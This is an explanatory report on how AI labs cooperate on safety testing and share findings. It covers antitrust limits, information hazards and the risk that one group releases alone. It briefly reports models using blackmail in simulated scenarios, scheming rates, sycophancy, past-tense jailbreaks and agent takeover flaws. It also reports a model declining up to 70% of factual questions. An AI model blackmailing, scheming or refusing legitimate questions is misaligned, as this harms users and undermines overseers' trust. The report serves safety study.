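| Following the developer's instructions when the user contradicts them | OpenAI | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
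| Resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks to get round a refusal | OpenAI | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Inventing facts | OpenAI | The Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but invented more |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Bowman and colleagues concluded that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned, although they saw worrying behaviour from all of them in simulations. In one set of fictional scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to change the scenarios for these two models, so their figures cannot be compared with those for the other models.

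OpenAI learned that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, still did well on tests its own staff had not designed. Anthropic's tests also confirmed problems OpenAI was already working on, including sycophancy, and covered unfamiliar subjects, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to the press.

Bowman and colleagues write that OpenAI's results taught them about limitations in Claude, but the details are in OpenAI's report. Claude was most vulnerable to jailbreaks that put a harmful request in the past tense, as if the user were asking about history. It also declined so many factual questions that OpenAI considered it less useful.

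Neither report shows that the exercise made a model safer. Both companies point to improvements in their next models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but those models came out within weeks of the tests, so the tests probably had little influence on them.

The comparisons between the two companies' models are rough, and the errors don't all favour the same company. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. OpenAI's models had to use tools through plain text instead of their usual format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using tools in about 6% of conversations. But OpenAI's testers had found some of their trick prompts by attacking particular models, including OpenAI's own, and then reused them on Claude, which may have different weak points. In one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI checked many results by hand and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between Claude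 and its own reasoning models. That correction favoured its competitor, which is a reason to take the report seriously.

Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, which didn't work with its software, and any test that required reading a model's private reasoning. The most serious limitation is that both companies tested only models already available to the public, so they would have missed a dangerous fault in an unreleased one.

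The companies disagreed somewhat about the effort involved. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, though it wanted more standard software next time. Bowman and colleagues thought close coordination took a lot of organising and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They saw more promise in publishing the tests for anyone to use. Publishing them would reach more developers, but it wouldn't give a lab the results of a competitor's unpublished tests.

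Two details of the exercise are worth copying. The labs exchanged results before publication to reduce misunderstandings, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who worked for neither lab, helped to arrange the exercise.

### The proposed binding agreement

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). The article is based on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Each company would use the other's developer interface to look for weaknesses and unexpected behaviour, and neither would keep data from the tests. The agreement was not complete by 22 September, and its terms could still change. The companies may have signed it since.

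A binding agreement would make it harder for a lab to withdraw after a bad result. But the reported terms cover only commercial models, not internal ones like the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The rule against keeping data could also make later disagreements about a finding harder to resolve, unless an independent group stores the transcripts.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Labs can also share information through an organisation they jointly support. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI when Felstead wrote in November 2025. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement under which members voluntarily share information with each other. Felstead notes that very few details of how this works are public.

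Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the agreement does any good. They would need to know how often members send reports, how quickly they send them after finding a problem, and whether anyone acts on them. The voluntary terms also do not solve the problem in the payoff table, because a member can read the others' reports without sending any of its own.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a description of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. But the Forum could publish yearly figures without revealing any weakness: the number of reports from each member, the typical delay, and how many reports led another member to change something. It would be reasonable for a funder or government that supports this kind of sharing to ask for these figures.

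### The planned standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published an essay on X calling for a standards body led by the United States. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that he suggested either a public–private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation with federal oversight. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms.

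Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held several working-group meetings from July onwards, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The talks began before Dario Amodei's 12 September essay calling on AI companies to slow down, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had already written that the company would help to build a voluntary scheme "with or without government support".

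The companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then went ahead without the government and planned their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers remained unclear.

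Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not decided whether their planned joint safety body would test models itself or only write standards, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible chief executives.

The body is best treated as a plan until the three companies announce its members and rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI's own statements in September describe only work towards creating one, although one news aggregator reported that the companies had formally launched it.

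On 3 December, the three companies and three other signatories of a White House accord on AI met government officials to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies committed to hiring an external auditor by 31 December and having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the standards body opens on the later of its two dates, the companies will have chosen their auditors before it can certify any.

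The comparison with FINRA is also weaker without federal oversight. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which a federal agency supervises, whereas a lab can leave a voluntary body if it dislikes the findings.

### What American competition law restricts

The main American rule on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts usually treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Labs can't assume that a lower risk of catastrophe would count as a benefit to competition.

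An agreement to limit output is normally illegal per se. Agreements between labs to delay a release, limit what their models can do or stop training could all fall into this category. Courts have sometimes made exceptions, such as when an industry can't offer its product without some cooperation. Sports leagues are the standard example, since teams have to agree on the rules before they can play each other.

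Dividing a market is also normally illegal per se. Two labs cannot legally agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, even to avoid duplicated effort. They also cannot agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even to fund safety research. Dividing up research tasks is probably much less risky, as long as both labs remain free to sell whatever they like to anyone.

Exchanging sensitive information is harder to judge. A lab that learns a competitor's prices or release dates may change its own plans, so the two can end up coordinating without agreeing to. Such exchanges are difficult to avoid in safety work, because access to an unreleased model may reveal what a competitor plans to sell.

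The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, and the Department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private companies can sue too, so labs still face legal risk even if federal officials signal support for their joint work.

In December 2024, the two federal agencies withdrew guidelines they had issued in 2000, which labs could consult to see how officials would assess joint projects. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which officials would normally presume a project lawful. One covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead thinks these zones would probably not have helped frontier labs, presumably because there are so few such labs. Losing the explanation of how officials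 would assess projects outside the zones may matter more.

### Existing routes to protection

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers some protection for joint research. Labs that sign a contract for a joint research venture can notify the Department of Justice and the FTC. Courts then have to judge activities covered by the Act under the rule of reason, and labs that lose pay only the actual damages instead of three times as much. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on safety tests, but it excludes market division and many restrictions on supplying products, so it may not cover a pause.

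Labs can also ask the Department of Justice to review a plan in advance. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable reply describes only the department's present intention and doesn't prevent a later case.

No frontier lab appeared to have asked for such a review when Felstead wrote. He suggests that labs may fear an unclear answer or an investigation. This is plausible, but the lack of requests also raises doubts about how much competition law holds them back. A company that doesn't want to help a rival can cite legal risk as an excuse. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption.

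### Three sample agreements

The table applies Felstead's analysis to three invented agreements. The ratings are a rough guide, since the result would depend on the exact terms and how the companies used them.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason | Ways to lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs test each other's public models and publish the results | Low | It is joint research that leaves both free to compete | Sign a contract and notify the agencies under the 1993 Act |
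| Four labs exchange reports on faults in unreleased models, including planned release dates | Medium | The dates could help them to coordinate launches | Have an independent group remove dates, prices and customers' names |
| Three labs promise not to train larger models until all three have passed a safety test | High | It limits output, and a court may refuse to consider its benefits | Ask the government to require the pause, or let each lab decide alone |

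Whether a pause by rival labs breaks competition law depends on how it comes about. If one lab pauses and another independently decides to do the same, there is no agreement that a court could find unlawful. If both pause because a law requires it, they don't break competition law either.

Using an independent auditor is riskier than either of these but safer than a direct promise between labs. Each lab would sign its own contract with the auditor and agree to pause if any participating lab's model failed. Felstead thinks this could still amount to a coordinated limit on output, because one company's failure would stop another's work. But because the auditor's tests would be objective, the labs could reasonably argue that a court should apply the rule of reason.

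OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing without the other project's consent, but it would presumably need that consent to assist. The resulting arrangement could create a legal problem because it could look like an agreement to limit output.

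### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wants the American government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety. Lehane told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't need one, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared their work to safety cooperation between airlines. Infocom, a Greek trade site, reports that he gave no details about the work. It also reports that lawyers have warned that coordination could count as a limit on output.

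Both men could be right about different kinds of cooperation. Lehane's view is reasonable for shared tests and standards, which courts would probably judge by the rule of reason. It is much less convincing if the labs agree among themselves to the slowdown that Amodei has called for.

The exemptions under discussion would do little to help companies agree to slow down. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies that share information about cyber threats, and Felstead supports a similar rule for risks from frontier models. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. In mid-September, Claims Journal reported that their proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, though any AI proposal had only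 a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. As described, the exemption would make information sharing safer but would not permit an agreed pause. Felstead suggests amending the 1993 Act to allow time-limited, reviewable pauses in response to a specific danger.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objects that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them stay ahead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. Cohere competes with these labs, so he has an interest in saying this, but the concern is serious. If a standard required a $5 million audit, the audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue and 5% for one with $100 million.

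The published rules of a standards body would help show whether Gomez is right. Smaller developers should have votes on the standards, a way to appeal a failed test, and audit fees that depend on the size of the company or the danger of the model. If only the founders can vote and everyone pays the same fee, governments would have good reason to refuse an exemption, even if the tests are sound.

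## Deciding what to share when a finding could be misused

Labs that share safety findings have to consider criminals and hostile governments as well as competitors. A test that catches a model giving dangerous help may also show someone how to get that help. Partners in a joint project should agree on what they will publish before they have a result that one of them is eager to announce.

### What counts as an information hazard

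The usual name for this problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom lists many types, including film spoilers and bomb designs, but three matter most for AI safety research.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the exact wording that gets a model past its safeguards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a skilled person can work out the details. Merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. People who want to do harm may not know which of their many options would work best, so a careful public ranking of society's weaknesses could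 save them a lot of searching.

Deleting the details from a paper removes the data hazard but may leave the idea and attention hazards. Secrecy can even attract attention, since people who discover an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

Bostrom also counts as an information hazard the risk that a competitor will benefit from information, including the loss of a firm's intellectual property. A lab could therefore accurately call a paper an information hazard when only its own profits are at risk, so its partners should ask who would be harmed if the paper were published.

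### Danger or commercial interest

Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and a lab usually has commercial reasons to withhold results too. Outsiders can't see a lab's motives, but they can look at who benefits from the secrecy. The risk of misuse justifies withholding details that would help someone carry out an attack, which seldom include how often the attack works. A lab that withholds the instructions but reports that the attack worked in 40% of trials is plausibly worried about misuse. If it also withholds the success rate while publishing results that flatter it, it is more likely to be avoiding embarrassment.

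Knowing what rivals already have also helps in judging why a lab withholds a method. A method that every competitor uses has little value as a trade secret, so a lab that still withholds it probably fears misuse or bad publicity. If rivals don't have the method and could profit from it, the lab may want to protect its commercial advantage as well as prevent misuse. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so publishing them could help both competitors and dangerous users.

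The best way to check whether a lab is withholding details for safety rather than commercial reasons is to let a neutral outsider read the full version. A lab that worries only about misuse loses little by showing the finding to a government institute or to an evaluator who has promised confidentiality. The outsider only has to confirm that the missing passages would help someone misuse the finding and that removing them doesn't distort the conclusions. METR did something similar when it assessed Anthropic's redactions. If a lab refuses, that suggests a commercial motive but doesn't prove one, since every additional reader could leak the finding.

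### When publication helps defenders

Publishing a dangerous finding can also reduce harm, because it can help people defend against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether publication is likely to help attackers or defenders more. They mainly consider deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science, so their analysis covers only some of the factors in a decision to publish.

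Attackers gain from a paper if they can apply it but could not have discovered its contents themselves or obtained them elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". How wide it is depends on what the researchers release. Ready-made code helps people with little skill, trained model weights help people who can't afford to train a model, and an original insight may help even experts.

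Sharing a finding helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, an effective solution exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically.

In other fields, publishing a finding helps defenders less. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publication would help defenders even less with nuclear weapons, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear attack.

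Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the lock problem, because it exploits habits that people can't easily give up. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise colleagues by their voices, and a software update can't change that. Automatic detection is only a partial answer. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a system to detect its articles. Articles that had got past the detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

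"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publication will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued on the other side that researchers need access to AI tools that could be misused so they can guard against malicious uses. His argument is good where publication would bring in many new defenders, but weaker where the main defender is a company like Facebook, which has enough AI researchers to discover the same thing itself.

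Another common objection to withholding a finding is that someone else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe set this aside and tell researchers to ask which choice they would want the whole field to make. Their rule makes sense for a journal or a group of labs that can influence others. But a team that knows a similar paper is coming out next month can prevent at most a month of misuse by staying silent, and it would be odd to ignore that.

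Their conclusion also fits some AI safety findings better than others. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can correct a weakness for all users at once. The comparison with software flaws works well in that case, but it fails for models with openly released weights because the developer can't recall the copies.

### Choosing a form of release

A team can turn these considerations into a short written assessment.

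1. Describe what the finding adds for a misuser. Compare it with what that person could already find, and consider how much skill, money and equipment they would still need.
2. Describe what it adds for defenders. Name the people who would develop a solution, and estimate how long it would take to reach users. A warning adds little if everyone already knows about the problem.
3. Estimate how soon others would make the same discovery. This is the longest period for which secrecy can help, and defenders should use it to prepare.
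4. List who needs the finding, and which part. A lab's security team may need the exact prompts, while a lawmaker needs to know how often the safeguards fail.
5. Choose the most open form of release that keeps the dangerous part from likely misusers, and set a date to review the choice.

| Form of release | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Misusers gain little, or defenders are ready | Nobody can withdraw it later |
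| Delayed publication | Defenders can correct the problem within a known time | Someone else may publish first |
| Summary without dangerous details | The public needs the result but not the method | Outsiders can't repeat the work |
| Named recipients only | A few people can build the defence | Any recipient may leak it, and newcomers miss out |
| No release | The possible harm is grave, no defence exists and few others could make the discovery | Nobody outside can correct mistakes |

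Suppose a university and an independent group find a prompt that defeats the safeguards of three companies' models and two open-weight models. Anyone could copy the prompt, so publishing it would help even unskilled people misuse the models. The companies need a month to fix their models, but nobody can fix every copy of the open-weight ones. The team could send the prompt to the companies and a government institute immediately, then publish the failure rates and the general type of weakness after 30 days. It should leave the prompt out of the paper because some copies of the open-weight models would still be vulnerable.

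### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups often have the same finding, and any one of them can make it public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many releases even if every group cares only about the common good. Each group estimates the value of releasing the finding, and some estimates are too high. The group with the highest estimate can release the finding even if all the others decide not to.

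If each of N groups has an independent chance p of wrongly releasing a harmful finding, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten groups decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful finding, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each group has about a 16% chance of error, and with only four groups the chance of a harmful release is about 50%.

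Joint work increases the risk of a wrongful release by giving more people the finding. If three partners can each publish without the others' consent, and each has a 5% chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of a wrongful release is 14%. But partners know who else has the finding and can agree on a rule for publishing it, while groups that make the same discovery separately may not know of each other.

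The 40% figure also assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same expert and always reached the same verdict, the chance would be 5%. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged separately otherwise, it would be about 23%.

A joint decision rule can reduce the risk much further. The table assumes ten independent groups, each with a 5% chance of wrongly supporting a harmful release and a 5% chance of wrongly opposing a useful one.

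| Approvals needed out of ten | Chance of releasing a harmful finding | Chance of withholding a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 9% | Almost zero |
| 6 | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 40% |

Giving every partner a veto therefore reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic partner decides for everyone. A majority vote does far better than either extreme. But the tiny figures in the third row hold only if the groups' errors are independent. If all ten groups always make the same mistake, every rule in the table fails 5% of the time. Adding one reviewer with different information could be more useful than adding five who have read the same papers.

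Groups that can't communicate can still account for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each group should release a finding only if it thinks a majority of those able to release it would approve, or if it estimates that the benefit is well above zero. In their model, which measures value in standard deviations, the best threshold for that estimate is 0.54 with two groups and 1 with four.

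Explaining a finding to people so they can vote on its release spreads it. If only those who already know about it vote, the vote leaves out everyone else whom a release could harm. It can also leave out people who chose not to do the research because they thought it too dangerous. A contract between a lab and a university could give each partner one vote and give a third vote to someone from a government institute.

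Bostrom and colleagues also concede that following the majority might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. In the original paper, Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that earlier scholars were perhaps too obedient.

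*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the narrower objection that people wrongly think the unilateralist's curse affects everyone who can act alone. This is right, because a group that allows for the chance of its own error will already have raised its threshold for sharing. A joint rule is still worth having, because partners can't easily tell whether the others have raised theirs. The rule should cover only dangerous technical details, so that an employee who learns that a lab has hidden a serious failure doesn't need a majority vote to report it.

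### Four attempts at restraint

Nuclear physicists had to decide whether to share dangerous findings in 1939. Bostrom and colleagues describe how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out and he feared that Germany was building a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had asked colleagues in several countries to keep such results secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in the spring, and the others soon did too.

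The silence lasted longer after American journals began to hold back papers on fission in 1940, because researchers could no longer break the agreement simply by submitting a paper. But secrecy had the side effect that Bostrom describes. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one too.

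The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began after two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had finished studying how the virus could become able to spread between mammals. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and that only people with a legitimate need receive those details. There was no working system for choosing those people or sending them the details across borders. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

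The clearest lesson for anyone planning joint work is to set up the list of recipients before it is needed. The pause also interrupted work at laboratories that had no part in either paper. Microbiologists had handled an earlier question better. In 1974 they stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers, and the next year they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California.

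OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in stages. In February 2019 it withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe report that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could do the same. One of the students pointed out that security researchers often delay publication for only about a month. OpenAI released the largest version that November.

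The students' success is good evidence that the delay would not have stopped a capable team. It is weaker evidence about people who could run a finished model but not train one. The delay also led to some joint work. OpenAI gave several outside research groups early access to the largest version to study misuse and detection. No comparison shows whether this made the eventual release safer.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent group in California, went furthest in restricting what it shared. Its *2018 Update* (2018) set out a policy of keeping most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI, which had no product to protect, worried that understanding better how to make AI safe might also help others build more powerful AI, possibly years later and in ways that nobody could predict.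 Its researchers also reported thinking more freely when they knew that their ideas would stay private.

MIRI accepted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with outsiders working on the same problems, and called this a real drawback. It invited them to get in touch or join the staff. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that MIRI's main non-public project had "largely failed". The director, Nate Soares, didn't know whether this was due to the project's execution, the difficulty of the subject or mistakes in the theory. According to MIRI (2024), the group started to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned towards communications and governance in 2023. In explaining this change, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024) describes alignment research as very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

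Secrecy may not have caused MIRI's project to fail, since the project was very ambitious and open research fails too. But it made the failure less useful to everyone else. Had the work been public, an outsider might have found a mistake in the theory in 2018, or could now avoid repeating it. Outsiders also can't judge whether publication would have been as risky as MIRI feared.

### What labs and government institutes withhold

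In 2025 and 2026, labs' safety reports have typically given a model's score on a dangerous task and a general description of the test, but not the full set of questions or the prompts that defeated the safeguards. There are good reasons to withhold both, since the prompts could help someone misuse a model, and test results are unreliable if the model was trained on the questions. Other omissions, such as the assurance checklist missing from METR's report on GPT-5, have less to do with danger.

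Government institutes usually report a weakness to the developer first. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of computers the agent was using. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day, and it later described them only in outline. Delayed publication suited this case well because one company could protect all its users at once.

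Readers could more easily judge such reports if labs gave a reason for each omission, such as misuse, security, privacy or commercial confidentiality. A government institute could then check a random sample of the passages a lab had marked as dangerous. If half of them were embarrassing to the lab but not dangerous, readers would have reason to doubt the lab's other claims of danger.

### Safety research between rival states

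A government may see researchers in a rival country both as partners and as people who could misuse a finding. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of working with them. Joint work could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology such as computer networks, or give someone a chance to plant a hidden weakness. The table shows how these risks apply to four areas of research.

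| Area | What makes it suitable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims such as how much computing power a training run used | The partners can limit checks to agreed facts | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, or a partner may build in a way to cheat |
| Shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | They mostly record existing knowledge | Governments may promote rules that favour their own companies |
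| Infrastructure, such as testing software or shared computers | General testing software reveals few secrets | Someone may misuse the computers or tamper with the software |
| Evaluations of models | Many tests, such as those for biased answers, need no sensitive information | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability could also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas, though they don't advise against work on the other two. Their ratings are informed judgements, and they didn't compare the areas' benefits. Protocols may be relatively safe because the partners learn little from each other. The choice of project within an area probably matters more than the area itself. For example, testing how well models handle different languages, which is a type of evaluation, seems much less risky than jointly designing a security chip for verification.

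Military rivals have sometimes shared limited information while protecting their secrets. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model.

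China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Under the usual guidelines, researchers should check sanctions lists, export controls and a partner's military links. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these rules cover the details of a particular technology, so a university group should also assess its own project against the four risks.

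### What restriction costs

The drawbacks of secrecy are easier to estimate than the harm it prevents. None of the four historical cases shows how much misuse restraint prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. A team can still calculate how large the danger would have to be to outweigh the drawbacks.

Suppose that withholding a method makes five groups each spend two months repeating the work, at $15,000 a month, for a total cost of $150,000. If misuse could lead to a $1 billion disaster, secrecy is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.015 percentage points. If the worst likely result is a $1 million fraud, secrecy would have to lower the chance by more than 15 percentage points. Secrecy is therefore much easier to justify for a finding about biological weapons than for one about fake product reviews.

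Giving the method to the five groups in confidence would avoid most of the duplicated work. If each group has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, so the team would keep roughly nine-tenths of the protection it would get from withholding the method entirely.

A list of trusted recipients mainly helps people the team already knows. A doctoral student at a little-known university may spend a year on a problem without learning that someone has solved it. The team can reduce this unfairness by letting anyone apply for access and by announcing the general subject of the finding, unless even that would attract people who would misuse it. Someone outside the team should decide on applications by a fixed deadline.

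If a lab wrongly concludes that a safeguard works and shares the finding only with trusted partners, they may all rely on it. At least one partner should have the time, money and access to repeat the main experiment, and permission to tell the others if the finding doesn't hold up.

Restrictions should also expire unless someone justifies renewing them. MIRI argued for potentially very long delays because it can take years to see where an idea leads. Such delays may be right for a new theory of intelligence, but a prompt that no longer works on any available model can usually be published much sooner.
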